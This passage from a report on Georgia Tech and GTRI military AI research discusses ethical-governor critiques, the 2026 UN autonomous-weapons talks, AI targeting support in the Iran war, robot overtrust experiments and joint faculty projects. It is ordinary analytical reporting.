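Matthias also says that the metaphor reduces morality to correcting deviations from a known right answer, which leaves out conscience and dissent. The criticism about correcting deviations fits the name "governor" better than it fits Arkin's software, which mainly vetoes attacks. The point about dissent is stronger, because a soldier can refuse an order that every written rule permits, while the governor can block only what someone has set it to block.

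Another objection is that the laws of war place duties on people. On this view, a commander who weighs civilian deaths against military advantage must actually consider the lives at stake, and a calculation that reached the same answer would not fulfil that duty. If software became better than soldiers at spotting civilians, an army could use it to advise them and leave the decision to a human. In Arkin's design, the operator accepts responsibility before the mission, without knowing whom the robot will find.

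Accountability raises a similar difficulty. Sharkey asks whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who approved the robot would be to blame if it killed the wrong people. Arkin's procedure makes responsibility clearer by naming an operator in advance, but it could also leave that person answerable for a software fault they had no means of detecting.

Sparrow rejects the claim that what matters is reducing the number of violations, arguing that the standard for protecting innocent people should be perfection. A soldier who negligently killed two civilians for every ten enemy fighters could not excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers killed three. This argument is convincing about the soldier's guilt, but less convincing about a commander choosing between two forces that will probably both make mistakes. If robots would kill fewer civilians, a commander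 who sent soldiers instead would have to justify the additional deaths.

Supporters of armed robots sometimes add that civilians would prefer the safer option. Sparrow thinks this preference does little to settle the debate, because people forced to choose between two armed threats have not freely consented to either.

Sparrow's deepest objection concerns enemy fighters, whom the law allows armies to kill. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons, in a relationship between one human being and another. If a robot chooses its target, no human has decided that this particular person should die, so that relationship seems to be missing.

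Sparrow sees the weakness in this argument. We could regard the robot as a tool, so that the relationship holds between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. Officers already fire cruise missiles at people they cannot identify. He therefore appeals to social convention instead. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead no pain, but we condemn it because of the contempt it expresses. He believes that sending a machine to kill people expresses similar contempt, treating them "like vermin", and that widespread public hostility to the idea supports his view.

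Sparrow's objection would lose much of its force if people came to see robots as ordinary weapons, though better engineering would not answer it. He admits that the objection is weaker than critics would like, but he still thinks it strong enough to justify a treaty, since other weapons became taboo only after long campaigns.

### A moratorium instead of a ban

In 2013 Arkin supported a moratorium on such robots, which Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for. In 2019 he and six other researchers, some of whom favoured a ban, proposed a renewable five-year moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people. No later statement of his position on regulation has turned up.

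Under a moratorium, states would not use the weapons until the technology met an agreed standard, but research could continue. Sharkey wants a total ban on developing autonomous targeting, partly because he expects states to use such weapons once they have them, even if the technology is not ready. The choice between the two depends largely on which objections one accepts. Someone who worries only about misidentified civilians has reason to wait for further testing. Good test results would not change Sparrow's argument from respect, so anyone who accepts it has no reason to wait for them.

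Sharkey hoped to follow the example of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. He credited them with reducing the use of those weapons even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. That precedent looks weaker now that Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in their war.

### The 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the convention's expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, at the end of a three-year mandate. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed that the November review conference open negotiations on rules.

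ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries at the UN talks agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) adds that the agreement left open whether any new measures would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement includes no ban or moratorium, so states may go on developing and using armed robots during the talks.

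Some armed robots are already in use. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign document, gives Ukraine as an example, although ABC News notes that widespread use has not yet begun. A 2023 Pentagon directive, still in force, requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, but CNN points out that "appropriate" is open to interpretation.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

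The most prominent recent use of military AI, in the US attack on Iran, was of a different kind. In March 2026 Georgia Tech republished an article about it from The Conversation under the title *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*. Jon R. Lindsay, who wrote it, is an associate professor of cybersecurity and privacy and of international affairs, and a former US Navy intelligence officer. He works in Georgia Tech's academic units, not at GTRI.

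Lindsay distinguishes automated weapons, which can select or attack targets themselves, from decision support systems, which give people information for planning. The US military used Maven, made by Palantir, and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to help it strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. Maven picks out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence, and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. Both are decision support systems, because humans make the final decisions.

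Lindsay argues that success and failure in war depend more on organisations than on machines, and that AI therefore makes human judgement more important. He acknowledges that people may give too much weight to what a computer recommends. Because of this risk, the proposal to keep software as an adviser protects civilians only if the human has the time and information to disagree.

On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, and the Washington Post found that the school was on a US target list, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Some press reports, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), blame outdated intelligence. If that is right, Arkin's governor might not have prevented the strike,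 since a robot using the same old records could have passed every check. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November, and Palantir denies that its software was at fault.

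## Joint AI research by GTRI and academic faculty

GTRI and the colleges have done joint AI research mainly through small internal grants, shared students and individual outside contracts. The internal grants come from a $25 million research portfolio that GTRI controls. The portfolio equals less than 3 per cent of the value of GTRI's new contracts in fiscal 2025, but GTRI can spend it on ideas that no sponsor has asked for, and some of it is open to professors.

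### Grants, fellowships and officers

The Hives programme lets early-career researchers run their own projects. Ben Riley, a US Navy veteran, founded it in 2015 to work on security problems for which the government has not yet issued a formal request. Applicants must be in their first six years at GTRI or be tenure-track assistant professors at Georgia Tech. According to GTRI (2025), successful applicants receive $25,000 in the first year, mostly for reading, planning and checking feasibility. The most promising projects get up to $40,000 in the second year to build something.

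Riley counts AI and disinformation among the suitable subjects. GTRI's *Hives Early Career IRAD projects focus on solving future national security challenges* includes a call for proposals with a deadline of 20 March 2026, so the programme is still running. But GTRI's own engineers led both projects it has described in detail, an airborne laser scanner for mapping underwater terrain and a mobile workshop for the Army. It is unclear how many professors have taken up the offer.

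Under the graduate fellowship, a GTRI researcher and a professor must jointly advise each student. According to Georgia Tech's *GTRI Graduate Student Fellowship Expands* (2022), GTRI launched the fellowship in 2021 with eight projects, all from the College of Engineering, and opened it to the other colleges a year later. It added seven projects in 2022 and seven more in 2023. Mark Whorton, then GTRI's chief technology officer, wanted to turn theoretical research on campus into national security applications.

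No fellowship cohort after 2023 has been found. GTRI's annual report for 2025 describes Hives and the officers' programme but does not mention the fellowship. GTRI may have ended it or stopped publicising it.

The officers' programme had taken 38 people by June 2025, after starting in autumn 2020. Georgia Tech's *How MGRP Develops Mission-Ready Leaders* describes one AI project from that year's group of nine. Ryan Luetjen, a future submarine officer, used drones and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to scan damaged military runways, and machine learning to assess how bad the damage was. The programme's projects do not necessarily involve a professor.

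Some GTRI researchers also hold adjunct posts in the colleges, though these posts don't guarantee joint research. Christopher Valenta, who led the laser scanner project, is an associate division chief at GTRI and an adjunct professor in the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering.

### The robot in the smoke

The best-known joint study, published in 2016, tested whether people would follow a robot out of a burning building. Robinette, who later worked at GTRI, ran the study for a doctorate that Alan Wagner and Ayanna Howard supervised. Wagner, who had worked on the ethical governor as Arkin's student, was by then a senior research engineer at GTRI, and Howard was a professor of electrical and computer engineering. Two research assistants from the College of Computing also took part. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for some of the work, which Howard's endowed chair also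 supported.

The team hoped that robots could one day guide people out of high-rise buildings. Evacuees often head for the entrance they know and ignore a closer exit, so a robot that redirected them might save lives. GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Nobody had told the volunteers that there would be an emergency.

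While the volunteers were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot lit up with red lights, its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

In the main test, the robot led 13 people straight to the conference room. With another 13, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. All 26 followed it in the emergency, according to the conference paper *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The team had expected the second group to distrust it.

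The researchers then made the robot's faults more obvious in three small follow-up trials. Wagner calls these trials "broken robot", "immobilized robot" and "incorrect guidance" in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. In some of the trials, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. Computerworld reports that five people who had seen it break down still followed it.

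In the incorrect guidance trial, the robot made its mistake during the fire itself, by pointing to a dark room with furniture in the way. Two of the six participants followed its directions and two stayed beside it. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, put the overall figures at 13 out of 13 for the robot that made no mistakes and 27 out of 29 for the faulty ones. Together, these reports give the following results:

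| Robot's behaviour | Participants | Followed or stayed with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the conference room | 13 | 13 |
| Went to the wrong room and circled | 13 | 13 |
| Broken robot | 5 | 5 |
| Immobilised robot | 5 | 5 |
| Pointed to the dark room during the fire | 6 | 4 |

These groups add up to 42, the number of volunteers GTRI said the team had recruited. But 30 people started the main test, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). Two never left the conference room, and the researchers removed another two from the study. The 42 therefore seem to be only the people whose results counted, excluding these four. If the two who stayed in the room are counted as not following the robot, the main result is 26 out of 28, which is still very high.

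The groups were also small. If a fifth of all people would refuse to follow a robot that had driven in circles, a group of 13 would still have no refusals about once in 18 attempts. The study shows that people commonly follow a faulty robot, but not that nearly everyone would.

### Did the volunteers trust it?

The result was surprising partly because the same team had found the opposite in simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had asked people to find their way through a virtual maze with an optional robot guide. When the researchers presented the maze as an emergency, a single failure by the robot halved people's willingness to follow it in the next round.

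The researchers offered several explanations for the difference. The robot may have seemed like an authority figure to people who had little time to think. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists others from the conference paper. The volunteers may have followed the robot out of politeness, because they knew they were in no real danger, or because they thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Students may also trust technology more than other people do.

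According to Wagner's slides, participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism, and few noticed the exit sign. The second finding is a problem for the word "overtrust". Wagner and colleagues define trusting a robot as believing that it will reduce a risk one has chosen to take, and the person must know that there is an alternative, but someone who never saw the other exit did not choose the robot over it. Most participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, though Wagner and colleagues suspected that they had inferred this afterwards from their own behavior.

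The study is good evidence that people will follow a faulty robot, but weaker evidence about why. The reason matters for prevention. If people overestimate the robot, telling them how often it fails could help. If they look only at the robot and miss everything else, a more visible exit sign might do more good.

The hidden operator is a less serious limitation, because the researchers were testing people's reactions and needed the robot to make the same mistakes each time. But it means the experiment doesn't show how often a robot working by itself would lead people the wrong way.

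### Later research on overtrust

No independent team appears to have repeated the test with a real robot and a smoke-filled building. In the closest later experiment, Booth and colleagues (2017) sent a robot to the locked entrance of a university dormitory to ask people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70 per cent of the time, and individuals did so about 80 per cent of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. This supports the finding that people defer to robots, and it avoids one weakness of the fire study because the participants did not know they were in an experiment.

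The robot's physical presence may be part of the explanation. In an earlier experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link. *The Development of Overtrust* instead emphasises danger, suggesting that people in danger may want to hand over responsibility and so rely on a faulty robot more than they would in safety. The fire study does not directly support either explanation, since it did not vary the level of danger or compare the robot with one on a screen.

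Wagner continued the research at Pennsylvania State University, mostly in simulation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that when a robot and a crowd went different ways, people were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. Wagner's earlier simulations with Robinette and Howard had found that a robot could regain trust after a mistake by apologising or promising to do better, if the message was well timed. An apology doesn't fix the underlying fault, however, so the same methods could lead more people to follow a faulty robot the wrong way.

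Simulations are convenient because a realistic mock fire is hard to stage and researchers can't put volunteers in real danger. But the 2016 study gives reason to doubt them, since people behaved so differently when the robot and the smoke were real. Wagner's group has therefore turned to virtual reality, which it hopes will feel more threatening than an ordinary screen. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored.

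*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of recent studies, lists robots' errors and poor performance among the factors that may reduce people's trust in them. But people may lose confidence in a robot and still follow it when an alarm is ringing and they can't think of anything better to do.

The Air Force's interest was in combat, where people under pressure have also deferred to machines. Sharkey, the critic of armed robots, responded to the study by calling for more research on how humans can keep deliberate control of weapons. Such deference could also undermine the responsibility advisor that Wagner had developed with Arkin, which depends on an operator who reads the rules and thinks about them. However, Wagner and colleagues point out that an evacuee cannot control the robot and so is in a very different position from an operator. The fire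 study doesn't show that trained operators defer to their machines, but it is a reason to test whether they do.

### Teaching a network without erasing what it knows

Faculty and GTRI have also worked together on machine learning for DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. In 2018 DARPA offered a team up to $2 million over two years if it met certain milestones. The team included Constantine Dovrolis, a professor in the School of Computer Science, Zsolt Kira, a senior research scientist at GTRI, and neuroscientists from Georgia State and Emory.

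The team wanted to solve catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a new task may lose its ability to do the previous one. This happens because the network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and training on the new task changes them. A self-driving car that learned to drive on snow, for example, might get worse on dry roads. Brains mostly avoid this problem, so the team planned to borrow ideas from them.

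GTRI's *Georgia Tech Team Receives DARPA Grant to Apply Neuroscience to Machine Learning* (2018) describes a proposal to copy the cortical column, a structure that repeats throughout the brain's cortex and may work as a memory and a predictor. Networks built from similar units might learn continuously from their surroundings without people labeling the data. The team also proposed selective plasticity, in which a network adjusts some connections for a new task and protects those that hold old knowledge. For safety, the team proposed an "artificial impulse control" system.

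Many computer scientists doubted that the brain was a useful guide and preferred statistical methods. Nobody knew exactly what cortical columns did, either. The plan dates from the start of the project, so it is not evidence that any of these ideas worked.

### The 2023 fellowships

Four of the seven fellowships for 2023 involved AI. Georgia Tech's *GTRI Graduate Student Research Fellowship Program Continues to Expand for Third Year* announced them before the research began, so it gives only the projects' aims.

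Ling Liu, of the School of Computer Science, and GTRI's Margaret Loper chose to work on analysing video close to the camera. Most systems send video to distant data centres, which takes a lot of bandwidth. Local devices avoid this, but they must recognise objects in real time and keep working when disrupted or compromised. Liu and Loper planned to develop algorithms to make object detection more robust in these conditions.

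Sehoon Ha, of the School of Interactive Computing, and GTRI's Robert Wright worked on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The software may perform well without anyone understanding its decisions. Ha and Wright proposed a "model-based" version, which also learns to predict the results of its actions. It could show users the results it predicts and why it rejected the alternatives. They intended it for power grids, medical treatment and self-driving cars.

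This is much harder than it is for the ethical governor, which only has to name a rule that a person wrote, because a system trained by reinforcement learning has no list of rules. The evacuation research also suggests that an explanation can make people more willing to follow a machine, so Ha and Wright would also need to check that users trusted the system less when it was wrong.

Ye Zhao, of the School of Mechanical Engineering, and GTRI's Stephen Balakirsky studied robots that handle objects in complex military environments. Normally a person has to steer such a robot or watch it constantly. Zhao and Balakirsky wanted a robot with a sense of touch that could plan a long series of movements by itself after a person gave it a task. They suggested search and rescue and manufacturing as other uses.

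The fourth project, "Generating Geopolitics", was in social science. Jon Lindsay, who later wrote about AI targeting in Iran, and GTRI's Nicholas Nelson planned to use ideas from security studies to identify realistic uses of AI in national security, along with risks such as bias and misuse. Disinformation appears in the project's full title, but Lindsay and Nelson did not explain in their published summary how they would study it.

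### Power grids and satellites

More recent joint work has included civilian infrastructure. GTRI's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes GridLogic, a project with the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering to protect electricity networks from attackers, including insiders. Because an insider can send commands that look legitimate, the researchers plan to use AI to learn how a power system normally operates and flag commands that make no sense in context. The US Department of Energy funds the project, and the partners include Georgia Power and the city of Marietta. A practical difficulty will be telling an attack from an unusual but sensible response to a storm or equipment failure.

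In another project with academic faculty, GTRI is trying to predict how satellites spin, which could help operators avoid collisions. Machine learning can make such predictions, but they may be unreliable and hard to interpret. The researchers are combining it with the known physics of satellite motion, partly so that operators will trust the results more. The problem in the evacuation study was too much trust, but in both cases people need to know when the machine is likely to be right.

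GTRI has also used part of Georgia AIM, a $65 million federal grant to Georgia Tech and its state partners, to develop an AI hub for disaster response in south-west Georgia. Its main partner is a regional planning agency, so the project is more a university-wide programme than a collaboration with professors. No AI project announced in 2026 has been found that names both a GTRI researcher and a professor.

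### The AI crisis simulation

In April 2025 Georgia Tech held a half-day exercise on the national security risks of advanced AI. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* and a second version of the article both state that GTRI researchers took part, but neither names them or describes what they did. The AI Safety Initiative designed the exercise with Georgia Tech's Model UN, so GTRI does not appear to have organised it.

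Faculty members played governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers gave them fictional press releases and intelligence reports about cyberattacks, rising tension over Taiwan and AI-enabled pathogens spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China closed the borders and brought back pandemic lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic instability in the game. The player representing OpenAI used the crisis to seek military contracts.

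Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, had not expected the lockdowns and thought they showed how unprepared countries might react. An exercise like this can reveal possibilities that its designers missed, but one player's decision in Atlanta is very weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.
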